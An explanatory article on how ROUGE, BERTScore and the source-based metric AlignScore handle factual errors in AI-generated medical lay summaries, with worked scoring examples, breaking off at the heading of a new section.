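# Whether ROUGE and BERTScore reward factually wrong lay summaries, and what AlignScore changes in medical summarisation

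## Lay summaries of medical research and how they are scored

A lay summary, also called a plain language summary, is a short account of medical research for readers without medical training. It usually appears beside a study's technical abstract and covers the same content in everyday words. Since about 2020 researchers have built software that writes such summaries, lately by prompting large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text. They compare these systems mostly with automatic scores. The two standard ones are ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a generated summary shares with a human-written one, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how close the two texts are in meaning. In the usual set-up neither score uses the study itself, so a summary that misreports the study might still score well. Newer metrics such as AlignScore check the summary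 against the study instead.

Stoll, Kerwer and colleagues (2022), in *Plain language summaries*, reviewed 90 articles and guidelines and found no agreement on what makes a good lay summary, or even on what to call it. "Consumer summary" and "translational abstract" are both in use. One sport psychology journal set a limit of 50 words, while Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews (studies that gather all the evidence on a question), allowed up to 700.

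Several journals of the open-access publisher PLOS require a study's authors to write a lay summary of 150 to 200 words, while expert editors at the life-science journal eLife write digests about twice as long (Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues, *Making Science Simple*, 2022). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) requires a drug trial's sponsor to submit a summary that laypersons can understand, normally within a year of the trial's end. Since 28 April 2026, sponsors of drug trials in the UK have had to offer participants a lay summary within 12 months. Patients and carers are the obvious readers, but *An Open Pharma Vision for company-sponsored biomedical research publications*, a position paper from a group with ties to drug companies, also lists general practitioners, nurses, journalists and policymakers.

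### What makes a lay summary different

An ordinary summary should be short and agree with the text it condenses. A lay summary must also be easy to follow, so its writer rewords technical terms, simplifies sentences, leaves out detail and explains what a specialist already knows. *PERCS* (Salvi, Chawla and colleagues, 2025), a collection of medical abstracts with summaries for four kinds of reader, includes an example that does all of this. The abstract concerns C-reactive protein, which the liver makes in response to inflammation. It reports on 11 children with a median age of 16 months whose first readings were below 1.0 mg/dL despite a bacterial infection. The lay version drops the median age, describes the reading as "surprisingly low", and adds that the protein usually rises during an infection.

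Goldsack and colleagues measured the same patterns across about 32,000 PLOS and eLife articles. Background took up 55 to 58% of the sentences in lay summaries, compared with 35 to 41% in abstracts. Results took up about 18% of lay summaries, compared with 31 to 35% of abstracts, and most of the abstracts' nouns, verbs and numbers did not appear in the lay summaries.

A good lay summary is supposed to look different from its source, which is a problem for any score that depends on resemblance. In PERCS, two physicians corrected every summary, and human raters then gave a sample of the lay versions 5.0 out of 5 for faithfulness. The lay versions still had the lowest BERTScore against the abstract, 0.81, compared with 0.89 for the summaries for medical experts.

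People can score lay summaries by rating them or by answering questions about them. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, used both methods with 150 online workers. The workers rated LLM-written and human-written summaries about equally, but answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. Only one of ten automatic scores, which works by question answering, predicted how well readers did; ROUGE and BERTScore had effects indistinguishable from zero. A later randomised trial by Devane, Pope and colleagues, *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* (2026), found almost identical comprehension (88.9% against 89.0%), but people had first checked the AI drafts and corrected numerical errors in them. Comprehension tests can also miss factual errors, because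 a reader can fully understand a false summary.

### Kinds of factual error

Most readers of a lay summary cannot check it against the article. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) argue that readable medical information with factual errors is probably worse than none. Five kinds of error matter most here. The dose example and the first row below follow Salvi and colleagues. The aspirin example comes from *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* by Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025). The other two are illustrations.

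| Kind of error | Source | Lay summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed finding | Drug A reduced symptoms. | Drug A had no effect on symptoms. |
| Changed number | Patients took 5 mg a day. | Patients took 50 mg a day. |
| Wrong population or comparator | The drug worked better than a placebo. | The drug worked better than the standard treatment. |
| Overgeneralisation | Aspirin lowered heart attack risk in patients over 50 but not in younger people. | Aspirin lowers the risk of a heart attack. |
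| False addition | The trial tested the drug in people with arthritis. | The drug, which also cures diabetes, helped people with arthritis. |

Real errors are often less obvious. Devaraj and colleagues examined ten paragraphs generated by a model trained on Cochrane abstracts and their plain summaries. One source reported no difference in operating time or complications between two kinds of surgery, but the simplified version said there was not enough evidence to know. Another paragraph kept the figure of 1,300 patients but omitted that all of them had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. Three of the ten had at least one error serious enough to lose the main idea. The sample was tiny, the model is old and the annotator was a linguistics student, so the rate means little, but the examples show what fluent mistakes look like. In a 2023 feasibility study,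 *The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries*, reviewers found major errors in three LLM-written summaries, all because the total number of participants was wrong.

Omissions are harder to classify because every lay summary omits most of its source. Vendeville and colleagues count an omission as an error only when the reader needs the missing fact. That depends on who the reader is, so two careful annotators may well disagree.

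### Faithfulness and factuality

*Faithfulness* is the agreement of a summary with its source, the article, abstract or report that it condenses. *Factuality* is agreement with what is true, whether or not the source contains it. The two usually go together, but a summary that repeats a misprinted dose from a trial report is faithful and not factual. If a summary of a diabetes trial adds that insulin is a hormone that lowers blood sugar, and the trial report never defines insulin, the addition is true but the source doesn't support it.

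Researchers disagree about whether that second summary is unfaithful, and much of the later evidence depends on which definition is used. Vendeville and colleagues treat a text as a set of facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. They define a faithfulness error as a generated fact that contradicts the source, and a factuality error as one that contradicts general knowledge but nothing in the source. They call a true, helpful fact that the source lacks a "clarification", not an error. *Faithful AI in Medicine* (Xie, Schenck and colleagues, 2023) is stricter. It also counts as an error any content that the source or existing knowledge can neither support nor refute, such as a mention of fluid around the right lung when the radiology report mentions only the left. If summaries are checked against the source alone, this stricter rule makes the insulin definition an error as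 well as the invented lung fluid.

Guidance for human writers also conflicts on whether a summary may add information. Cochrane tells its authors to add nothing new, but Stoll and colleagues accept background information that helps a lay reader. *FactPICO* (2024), a study of plain summaries of clinical trials, argues for leniency because plain language often requires added content, which ordinary summarisation treats as fabrication. Such additions are usually called *elaborative explanation*.

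In the collection that Vendeville and colleagues built from simplified scientific sentences, 13.5% of 2,659 annotations recorded a contradiction of the source and only 0.9% recorded a conflict with general knowledge alone. These figures are uncertain because when five annotators labelled the same sentences for errors of information, their agreement was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The terminology is also inconsistent. Salvi and colleagues use the heading "factuality" for a rating of how well a summary matches its abstract, which is faithfulness.

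### Comparing with a reference or with the source

A *reference summary* is a human-written summary with which software compares a generated one. ROUGE and BERTScore are *reference-based* metrics in their normal use. *Source-based* metrics, AlignScore among them, compare the generated summary with the article or abstract. (Xie and colleagues use "reference" for the source document, which can confuse anyone who reads across the field.)

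Suppose a trial enrolled 80 patients, but the human-written reference summary omits the number and a generated summary gives it as 800. Comparing the generated summary with the reference cannot show that 800 is wrong, and a summary that gave the correct number would get no credit for being correct. Comparing it with the source article would reveal the error. Now suppose the reference explains what insulin is and the article does not. A generated summary with the same explanation gets credit from a reference-based score but may lose marks on a source-based one.

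References can also be wrong. Devaraj and colleagues compared professionally simplified news sentences, a standard test set, with the originals and found that 11% contained an insertion that changed the main idea. Some of these insertions are artefacts of splitting documents into sentences, since the added fact may have come from the sentence before. Even so, a metric that compares summaries with a reference rewards those that repeat its errors.

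### Entailment, rank correlation and AUC-ROC

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "All 80 patients recovered" entails "some patients recovered", but not the reverse. Entailment is a natural test of faithfulness because a faithful sentence should follow from the source. It catches overgeneralisation in particular, since a benefit for patients over 50 does not entail a benefit for everyone.

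*Rank correlation* measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items, from -1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). If an expert ranks four summaries A, B, C, D from best to worst and a metric ranks them A, C, B, D, the two rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs. Kendall's tau subtracts disagreements from agreements and divides by the number of pairs, which gives (5 - 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the difference between each summary's two ranks and is 0.8 here.

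Devaraj and colleagues computed BERTScore between simplified sentences and their originals, then used Spearman's rho to compare the scores with human labels of error severity. A good metric should fall as errors get worse, giving a correlation near -1. The correlation was -0.75 for deleted information, -0.40 for inserted information, and -0.13 for substitutions, which include changed numbers and altered claims. The sentences came from news and Wikipedia, and substitutions were rare among them, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the weak result for substitutions is a concern in medicine, where a substituted dose matters far more than a missing aside.

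*AUC-ROC* is the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5. If two correct summaries score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct summary scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Vendeville and colleagues report 0.68 for FactCC, a model trained to spot factual inconsistency, and 0.23 for BERTScore. The BERTScore figure is ambiguous because the caption of the results describes the target as "any error" and the column heading describes it as "no error". If the target is "no error", 0.23 means that faulty sentences usually outscored sound ones, and if it is "any error", it means the reverse.

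### Three senses of "reward"

A metric can reward a wrong summary in three senses, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

*Tolerance* means that the score stays high despite an error. If 5 mg becomes 50 mg in a 200-word summary, the other 199 words stay the same, so a score based on shared words barely changes. Tolerance can be tested by inserting an error into a good summary and comparing the scores before and after.

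*Misranking* means that a wrong summary outscores a correct one. Suppose the reference is "The drug reduced pain in children". The wrong summary "The drug reduced pain in adults" shares five of the reference's six words, while the correct summary "Children who took the medicine hurt less" shares two. A metric that gives 0.97 to a correct text and 0.96 to the same text with a wrong dose is tolerant of the error but still ranks the two correctly. But real summaries also differ in wording, and if wording moves the score by 0.10 while a wrong dose moves it by 0.01, the order of two real summaries depends mostly on wording.

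*Selection* means that people choose or train systems by the metric and end up with more wrong output. Devaraj and colleagues list several simplification systems that use a similarity score to pick the best of several candidate texts or as part of the training signal. Showing that a metric misranks constructed examples does not prove this harm, because the systems being compared must actually produce such pairs. A metric can also fail here by barely changing when accuracy improves. Xie and colleagues describe a summariser of radiology reports that Delbrouck and colleagues trained to raise a score for matching medical facts. That score rose by 2.3 to 5.0%, while ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, rose by 0.3 to 0.5%. Someone choosing between the old and new systems by ROUGE-L would have seen almost no reason to prefer the more accurate one.

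## What ROUGE and BERTScore measure

In the early 2000s the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a large evaluation of summarisation software backed by the US standards agency NIST, had people judge how much of a human-written summary's content each generated summary covered. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple evaluation of this kind takes more than 3,000 hours, and offered a program to do the judging instead. ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Lin assumed that summaries with the same content would use many of the same words.

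Lin designed ROUGE to measure coverage. The DUC judges' coverage scores recorded how much of the reference appeared in a summary, but not whether the rest of the summary was accurate. Lin did not test ROUGE on false statements.

### Counting shared words

An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Each has three forms:

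- precision = shared n-grams / n-grams in the generated summary
- recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference summary
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts as shared once. Lin's original formula measured only recall, which worked at DUC because the organisers capped the length of every summary. Without a cap, a system can raise its recall by writing more. Most papers now report the F1 of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* is a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text. In it, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) trace this custom to a 2015 paper by Rush and colleagues and find no experiment supporting the choice.

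ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the generated text, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and F1 combines them as before. Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman". Both "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" share only the word pair "the gunman" with it, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to "police kill the gunman" and 0.5 to the reversed version.

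ROUGE-L penalises changes in word order, but only modestly. If the reference is "The drug worked better than the placebo" and the summary is "The placebo worked better than the drug", ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1, ROUGE-2 is 0.83 and ROUGE-L is 0.71.

The problem is clearer when a study finds no effect. Suppose the reference is "The drug did not lower the risk of stroke" and one candidate omits "not". All eight of the candidate's words are in the nine-word reference, so ROUGE-1 precision is 8/8, recall is 8/9 and F1 is 0.94. Six of its seven word pairs are among the reference's eight, so ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.80. ROUGE-L F1 is also 0.94 because the eight words are in the same order. A second candidate that reports the finding correctly in everyday words, but shares only "the" with the reference, would score much lower.

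| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: "The drug did lower the risk of stroke" | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correct: "People taking the medicine had just as many strokes" | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

Stemming, an option that strips word endings, makes "strokes" match "stroke" and raises the correct sentence's score from 0.11 to 0.22. Another option deletes common function words before counting, which usually improved agreement with the human ratings in Lin's tests. But the deleted words often include "not", and removing "the", "did", "not" and "of" reduces both the wrong sentence and the reference to "drug lower risk stroke", so the wrong sentence scores 1.

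One wrong word lowers ROUGE less in a long summary than in a short sentence. If a 200-word summary matches its reference except for one wrong dose, ROUGE-1 falls only from 1 to 0.995 and ROUGE-2 to 0.99. Gehrmann and colleagues report anecdotally that different software wrappers around the original ROUGE program can shift a score by more than half a point out of 100. If so, changing the wrapper can move the score as much as a wrong dose does.

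### BERTScore step by step

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to avoid penalising rewording. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU, the standard word-matching score for machine translation, gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore instead compares the words by meaning.

1. Software splits both texts into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs each text through a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. The model turns every token into a long list of numbers, its *contextual embedding*, which depends on the surrounding words. "Cold" therefore gets one embedding in "a cold room" and another in "a cold and a cough".
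2. The program computes the *cosine similarity* of every token in one text with every token in the other. This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings when they are treated as arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Each token takes its most similar partner in the other text. This is *greedy matching*: several tokens may take the same partner, and a token always gets one, however poor.
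4. The program averages these best similarities. Over the reference's tokens the average is recall, over the generated summary's tokens it is precision, and F1 combines the two with the same formula as in ROUGE.

For a reference with m tokens x and a generated summary with n tokens y, this comes to:

- recall = (1/m) × the sum, over all x, of the highest cos(x, y) for any y
- precision = (1/n) × the sum, over all y, of the highest cos(x, y) for any x

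BERTScore can give rare words more weight by multiplying each token's similarity by the negative logarithm of the share of reference texts that contain it. If 800 of 1,000 reference summaries contain "not" and two contain "37", their weights are 0.22 and 6.2 with natural logarithms, so a missing "not" hardly counts compared with a missing "37". Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting helped in scoring image captions but made little difference in translation, and they left it off for most of their experiments.

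### Why a small error costs little

BERTScore gives credit for paraphrase because words used in similar ways get similar embeddings. It matches "foreign" with "imported", and in the stroke example it can match "drug" with "medicine". Word order matters less than in ROUGE-2, since a token may match one anywhere in the other text.

If a summary drops the "not" from "The drug did not lower the risk of stroke", every remaining token has an identical partner in the reference. If identical words score 1 and the unmatched "not" scores 0, BERTScore precision is 1, recall is 8/9 and F1 is 0.94, the same as ROUGE-1. In practice, "not" will partly match another token, which raises the score. But the embeddings depend on context, so "lower" after "did not" should differ somewhat from "lower" after "did", which reduces the score. The size of that reduction depends on how much negation changes the language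 model's embeddings.

Earlier tests reviewed by Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* indicate that BERTScore reacts weakly to negation. Ettinger (2020) gave BERT sentences with the category of a thing blanked out, and BERT filled in the thing's true category whether or not the sentence contained a "not". Leung and colleagues (2022) ran BERTScore and a related metric on 20 sentence pairs, some equivalent and some negated, and the negated pairs still got high similarity scores. Koch and colleagues (2022) damaged sentences in several ways, and the scores from the metrics they tested fell for most kinds of damage but stayed relatively high for negation.

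Antonyms cause a similar problem, because words like "great" and "terrible" occur in the same sorts of sentence, and a model that learns meaning from context gives them similar embeddings. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, took 100 restaurant reviews and changed one word in each, either harmlessly or so that the opinion flipped. Changing "best" to "worst" in a sentence about pizza gave a BERTScore of 0.86, compared with 0.90 for a harmless edit to the same sentence. The flipped versions averaged 0.85 across all the reviews, and none of the three metrics tested separated harmless from harmful edits by more than three points out of 100. *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021) also reports a BERTScore of 0.85 for a translation that differs from the reference only in using "anger" instead of "happiness".

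Saadany and Orăsan also report a case from translated tweets in which a wrong translation scored higher than an acceptable one. A sentence that turned "happiness" into "anger" and reworded another phrase scored 0.89, while an acceptable translation that began "My love is like clouds" instead of "Sweetie like clouds" scored 0.52. The two have different references, so these scores don't compare two translations of the same sentence. Still, averaging the scores would credit the wrong translation more than the acceptable one, and a threshold between them would keep the wrong one and reject the acceptable one.

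BERTScore can also miss a wrong number. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes an automated search for edits that damage a sentence without lowering its BERTScore. One edit changed "seven" coworkers to "eight", and the score rose by 0.28%. Because the search looks for the worst cases, it shows that such edits exist but gives little indication of how common they are. When the researchers turned the patterns they had found into general rules, the rules worked on only some of the sentences.

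Anschütz and colleagues made a broader comparison, though for other metrics than BERTScore. They used a benchmark of damaged translations to measure how strongly BLEURT, a BERT model trained on human ratings, reacts to each kind of damage. Its reaction was 0.81 to a completely unrelated sentence, 0.15 to a negation, 0.09 to an antonym, 0.06 to a misspelling and 0.05 to a replaced number. They then trained a small version of BLEURT on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased sentences. Its reaction to negation was 0.93, but its reaction to a replaced number was only 0.09, compared with 0.28 for a misspelling. Training a metric to react to one kind of error evidently does not make it sensitive to all the others. That is discouraging for medicine, where the dose and the direction of the effect both have to be right.

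In an appendix to the BERTScore paper, Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 pairs of German-to-English translations and references from most similar (1) to least similar (560), once by human rating, once by BERTScore and once by BLEU. Some of the largest disagreements between the rankings involved factual differences between the translation and the reference.

| Reference wording | Translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
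|---|---|---|---|---|
| the German language | English | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| Monday night | the night of Tuesday | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| 5ft 11in | 1,80 metres | 124 | 551 | 528 |
| the majority of staff are men | the men predominate among the staff | 77 | 525 | 553 |

The rows with the wrong language and the wrong day scored in the top quarter on BERTScore, while a correct unit conversion and a correct paraphrase scored near the bottom. Lay summaries are full of conversions and paraphrases, so the low scores for correct ones are at least as worrying as the high scores for errors. Embeddings help most when one word replaces another, and much less when a whole phrase is reworded, such as "did not lower the risk of" becoming "had just as many".

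### Why raw scores crowd together

BERTScore can range from -1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues found that actual scores cover a much smaller range, perhaps because of how language models arrange their embeddings. Even unrelated sentences score fairly high, because BERTScore matches each token with the most similar token in the other sentence. To make scores easier to interpret, the researchers proposed an optional rescaling. They paired a million random sentences, took the average score b as a baseline, and replaced each score s with (s - b) / (1 - b), so that unrelated text scores near 0.

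Raw BERTScore values fall in a narrow range. In the published figures, one German-to-English translation system had a raw F1 of 0.943 and a rescaled F1 of 0.664, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Raw scores from RoBERTa-large, the model used, therefore run from roughly 0.83 for unrelated text to 1 for identical text, and a score of 0.90 is only about 40% of the way up that range. Three competing systems on the same task had raw recall between 0.9417 and 0.9425.

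Rescaling multiplies every gap between scores by the same factor, about six here, so it does not change rankings. The narrow band is mainly a problem for readers, because a meaningful drop of 0.01 can look trivial and a poor summary can look respectable. It also makes scores from different papers hard to compare. The 0.52 that Saadany and Orăsan report could hardly be a raw RoBERTa-large score, because random sentences score far higher, so they must have used another model or rescaled scores. Gehrmann and colleagues complain that papers often report a BERTScore without naming the model used.

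### The case for closeness

ROUGE and BERTScore may still help in judging accuracy. The argument for them is that a summary close to an expert's good reference is probably good too. Many errors reduce that closeness. An invented side effect lowers precision because the extra words have no counterpart in the reference, and leaving out the main result lowers recall. Researchers also rarely use either metric to check a single sentence. They average scores over hundreds of summaries, so accidents of wording should partly cancel out.

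There is decent evidence that ROUGE tracks how much content a summary covers and that BERTScore captures some of a text's meaning. On DUC's 2002 data, Lin found that systems' average ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with their average coverage ratings from human judges. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs of questions made by swapping words, such as flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. Its AUC-ROC was 0.69, against 0.54 for ROUGE-L, so it captures some information about who did what to whom. It also correlated better than ROUGE-L with human ratings of how well a shortened text kept the original's meaning (0.58 against 0.51). In Saadany and Orăsan's study, the average BERTScore of back-translated English tweets fell steadily as the mistranslations of sentiment got worse, unlike METEOR, an older metric that matches words,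 word stems and synonyms.

The best recent support from biomedicine comes from *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues, 2026), which ran 62 summarisers on 1,000 abstracts and scored the results with 12 automatic metrics, including ROUGE and BERTScore. Eight experts then rated summaries from the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked systems, without knowing which system had written each one. The top two averaged 4.6 out of 5 for consistency, and the bottom two averaged 2.2 and 1.4. A very bad summariser gets its facts wrong and also writes little that resembles the reference, so the metrics give it a low score.

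But this was an easy test, because the bottom two systems were so poor that experts also marked them far down for relevance, and one of them for fluency. The ranking came from a composite of all 12 scores, including several that check facts against the source, so it doesn't show that ROUGE or BERTScore works on its own. Across the 62 systems, the word-overlap and similarity scores correlated only weakly with the fact-checking scores, and sometimes slightly negatively. The experts could not tell the top two systems apart. Choosing between two competent systems is the more usual problem today, and closeness to a reference summary helps less there. Gehrmann and colleagues cite work by Peyrard (2019) and by Bhandari and colleagues (2020) in which automatic metrics disagreed with one another when the summaries were similar in quality.

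Averaging scores over a test set can still hide factual errors. Suppose system A gets one number wrong in every tenth summary and system B never does. In a 200-word summary, one wrong word lowers ROUGE-1 by at most about 0.005, so A's average falls by at most about 0.0005. If A's style is slightly closer to that of the references and this raises its score by 0.01, the gain is twenty times the loss. Averaging evens out random differences in wording but not consistent differences in style. Lay summarisers differ in style on purpose, since some explain more, some simplify more and some stay close to the abstract.

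It is also somewhat unclear what kind of similarity these metrics measure. Gehrmann and colleagues report that Deutsch and Roth (2021) found many similarity metrics better at capturing whether two summaries share a topic than whether they share information. Two summaries can share a topic even if one says a drug works and the other says it doesn't.

### When there is only one reference

Similarity to reference summaries is better evidence of quality when the references cover the many ways of writing a good summary. Most lay-summary datasets have only one reference per article, but in Lin's results, adding references made at most a small difference. On the 2001 DUC data, using three references instead of one raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.76 to 0.80 for ROUGE-1 and from 0.83 to 0.86 for ROUGE-L. On the 2002 data, two references did no better than one.

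Those tests are limited as evidence about lay summaries in two ways. Lin compared the averages of whole systems, each over 149 or 295 summaries, which reveals little about any single summary. The human judges also measured coverage against one human-written summary, so they too would have marked down a summary with different but equally good content. The tests show that ROUGE can reproduce a comparison with one reference, but not whether one reference is enough. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that a few references cannot represent all acceptable outputs, especially in open-ended tasks. They cite work by Dorr and colleagues (2005) in which ROUGE did worse on summaries that were not extractive, meaning not made mostly of wording copied from the source. Good lay summaries are among the least extractive.

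A second reference does not always raise a correct candidate's score above a wrong one's. If the stroke example also had the reference "People who took the medicine had just as many strokes as people who did not", eight of the correct candidate's nine words would appear in it. Against this reference, the correct candidate's ROUGE-1 is 0.67 and the wrong candidate's is 0.17. But the wrong candidate still scores 0.94 against the original reference, and the usual rule with several references is to take the highest score, so it stays ahead by 0.94 to 0.67. Lin's own program averages over subsets of the references, which with two references means a plain average, and the wrong candidate still scores higher, by 0.56 to 0.39. Under the highest-score rule, more references can raise the score of a correct paraphrase, but they can never lower the score of a false sentence that resembles one of them.

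Generating more summaries does not correct for a flawed reference. In *Small language models applied in text summarization task of health-related news*, Guimarães, Colaço Junior and colleagues (2026) used every system to summarise each of 421 Brazilian news articles 35 times, for 14,735 summaries per system. A single outside researcher with a background in journalism had written one reference for each article. The repetitions show how much a system's output varies from run to run, but all 35 versions share the same reference, so its omissions and errors affect every score. The best systems reached an average ROUGE-1 of 0.53. The researchers conclude in the abstract that these systems condense essential information better than the human summaries do. The scores can't support that, because ROUGE and BERTScore measured similarity to the human summaries, which a system can at most match.

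## How AlignScore and other source-based metrics work

AlignScore checks a summary against its source one sentence at a time and averages the results into a score between 0 and 1. To check a sentence, a language model estimates the probability that a passage of the source supports it.

*Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (Zha, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes ALIGN, a related model from the developers of AlignScore that uses the same definition of support. A text is *aligned* with a passage if the passage supports everything in the text. Given the passage "I have been in Kentucky, Kirby", the sentence "I have been in the US" is aligned. "I have been in Europe" is not, because the passage contradicts it, and neither is "Kentucky has the best fried chicken", because the passage gives no evidence for it. Alignment is therefore close to entailment, and a true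 statement that the source doesn't support fails the test just as a false one does.

### From pairs of texts to one score

*Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) sets out the steps for a Russian version, which has the same structure as the English one:

1. The program splits the source into overlapping chunks of about 350 tokens, perhaps 250 words, cutting only between sentences.
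2. It splits the summary into sentences.
3. For every pair of a summary sentence and a chunk, the model estimates three probabilities that add up to 1: that the chunk supports the sentence, that it contradicts the sentence, and that it does neither. Only the probability of support goes into the score.
4. For each summary sentence, the program keeps the highest probability of support from any chunk.
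5. It averages these highest values over all the sentences.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) gives the formula. For a summary S with n sentences s, and a source D with chunks d:

- AlignScore(S, D) = (1/n) × the sum, over all s, of the highest alignment(s, d) for any d

AlignScore uses the same arithmetic as BERTScore precision, but scores the summary's sentences instead of its tokens, and measures how well the source supports them instead of how similar they are to the reference.

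AlignScore splits the source into chunks because RoBERTa, its underlying language model, can process at most 512 tokens at once, and truncating a long source would discard evidence. It also splits the summary into sentences, because a model that scores the whole summary at once can miss an unsupported sentence. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) gave an entailment model a whole document and a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence. The model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. When they paired the sentences one by one, the same model gave the unsupported sentence a probability of at most 0.04 against any sentence in the document.

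### The stroke example with a source

Suppose that the trial report behind the stroke example has three chunks (real ones would be much longer):

- Aim: "We tested whether the drug lowers the risk of stroke in 4,000 adults with high blood pressure."
- Results: "Over three years, 120 of the 2,000 patients on the drug and 118 of the 2,000 on placebo had a stroke."
- Side effects: "Headache was more common on the drug than on placebo."

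Two summaries each have two sentences. They share the sentence about headaches but differ in the one about strokes. The probabilities of support in this table are invented.

| Summary sentence | Aim | Results | Side effects | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: "People taking the medicine had just as many strokes" | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Wrong: "The drug did lower the risk of stroke" | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
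| In both: "Headaches were more common with the drug" | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The correct summary scores (0.90 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.93 and the wrong one (0.10 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.53. ROUGE-1 ranked the two stroke sentences in the opposite order. If the model's estimates are good, rewording a summary lowers its score only slightly, while reversing the finding lowers it a lot.

Keeping only the highest value can give a wrong sentence a high score, because trial reports often cite earlier findings that they go on to overturn. Suppose the introduction also says that "earlier trials found that the drug lowered the risk of stroke". The wrong sentence might score 0.85 against that chunk. Step 4 would then keep the 0.85 and discard the low value from the results, although the results contradict the sentence.

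Statements of a study's aim carry a similar risk. In an example from *FactPICO*, an abstract described a study that aimed to determine whether raloxifene prevents the effects of diabetes on bone strength in rats. The summary by the language model Llama-2 said that raloxifene can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones. The aim contains nearly the whole claim, so a checker has to recognise that "whether" makes it a question.

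### The model and its training

The alignment model processes the chunk and the sentence together and is trained to classify the relation between them, whereas BERTScore runs the two texts through its model separately. A "not" that appears in only one of the texts can therefore change the alignment model's output directly, if the training examples included such cases.

AlignScore's larger version has 355 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples, according to *MiniCheck* (2024). *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) lists seven kinds of training task:

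- entailment (also called natural language inference, or NLI)
- fact verification
- paraphrasing
- semantic similarity
- question answering
- information retrieval
- summarisation

Zha and colleagues train one model on these different tasks by turning the examples into pairs, each with a text and a statement to check against it. In a reading test, the text is the passage and the statement is the question joined to a possible answer. The pair counts as aligned only if the answer is right. In information retrieval, the text is the document and the statement is the search query. For ALIGN, they also made unaligned examples by blanking out a quarter of the tokens in a text and using a small language model to fill the gaps.

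They then tested what the mixture of training data contributes, using a smaller version of ALIGN. Trained on entailment data alone, it averaged 64.0 across six kinds of language task, and with all the training data it averaged 82.5. Most of that gain came on the tasks whose own data they had added. The entailment score rose only from 69.0 to 70.9. Broad training evidently lets the model handle many kinds of text pair, but there is less evidence that it improves the core judgement of whether one text follows from another. Removing the artificial examples raised the average slightly, to 82.9.

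### One false sentence among many

Suppose nine of a summary's ten sentences score 0.95 and the tenth, which is false, scores 0.05. The average is (9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.86, which is 0.09 lower than if the tenth sentence were true and also scored 0.95. An accurate summary whose sentences each score 0.85, perhaps because it rewords more freely, averages 0.85 and ranks just below the one with the false sentence.

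An error lowers the score less in a longer summary. In an example from Laban and colleagues, whose SummaC metric averages in the same way, the three sentences have highest values of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average is 0.67, and would be 0.985 without the unsupported sentence. In a summary of 20 sentences, the same error would lower the score by about 0.05. A system can therefore offset an invented claim by adding safe sentences copied from the source. Every sentence also has the same weight, so a false statement about where the trial took place lowers the score as much as a false dose.

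AlignScore could report the lowest sentence score instead of the average, but a single mistake by the model could then determine the result. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of true sentences, and its mistakes are independent, about 40% of fully correct ten-sentence summaries will contain at least one rejected sentence. Reporting both the average and the lowest score would take no extra computation, since the program has already calculated them. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, cite Zhong and Litman (2025), who found that a less drastic change, taking a text's structure into account when combining sentence scores, can improve error detection in long documents.

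### Evidence in more than one place

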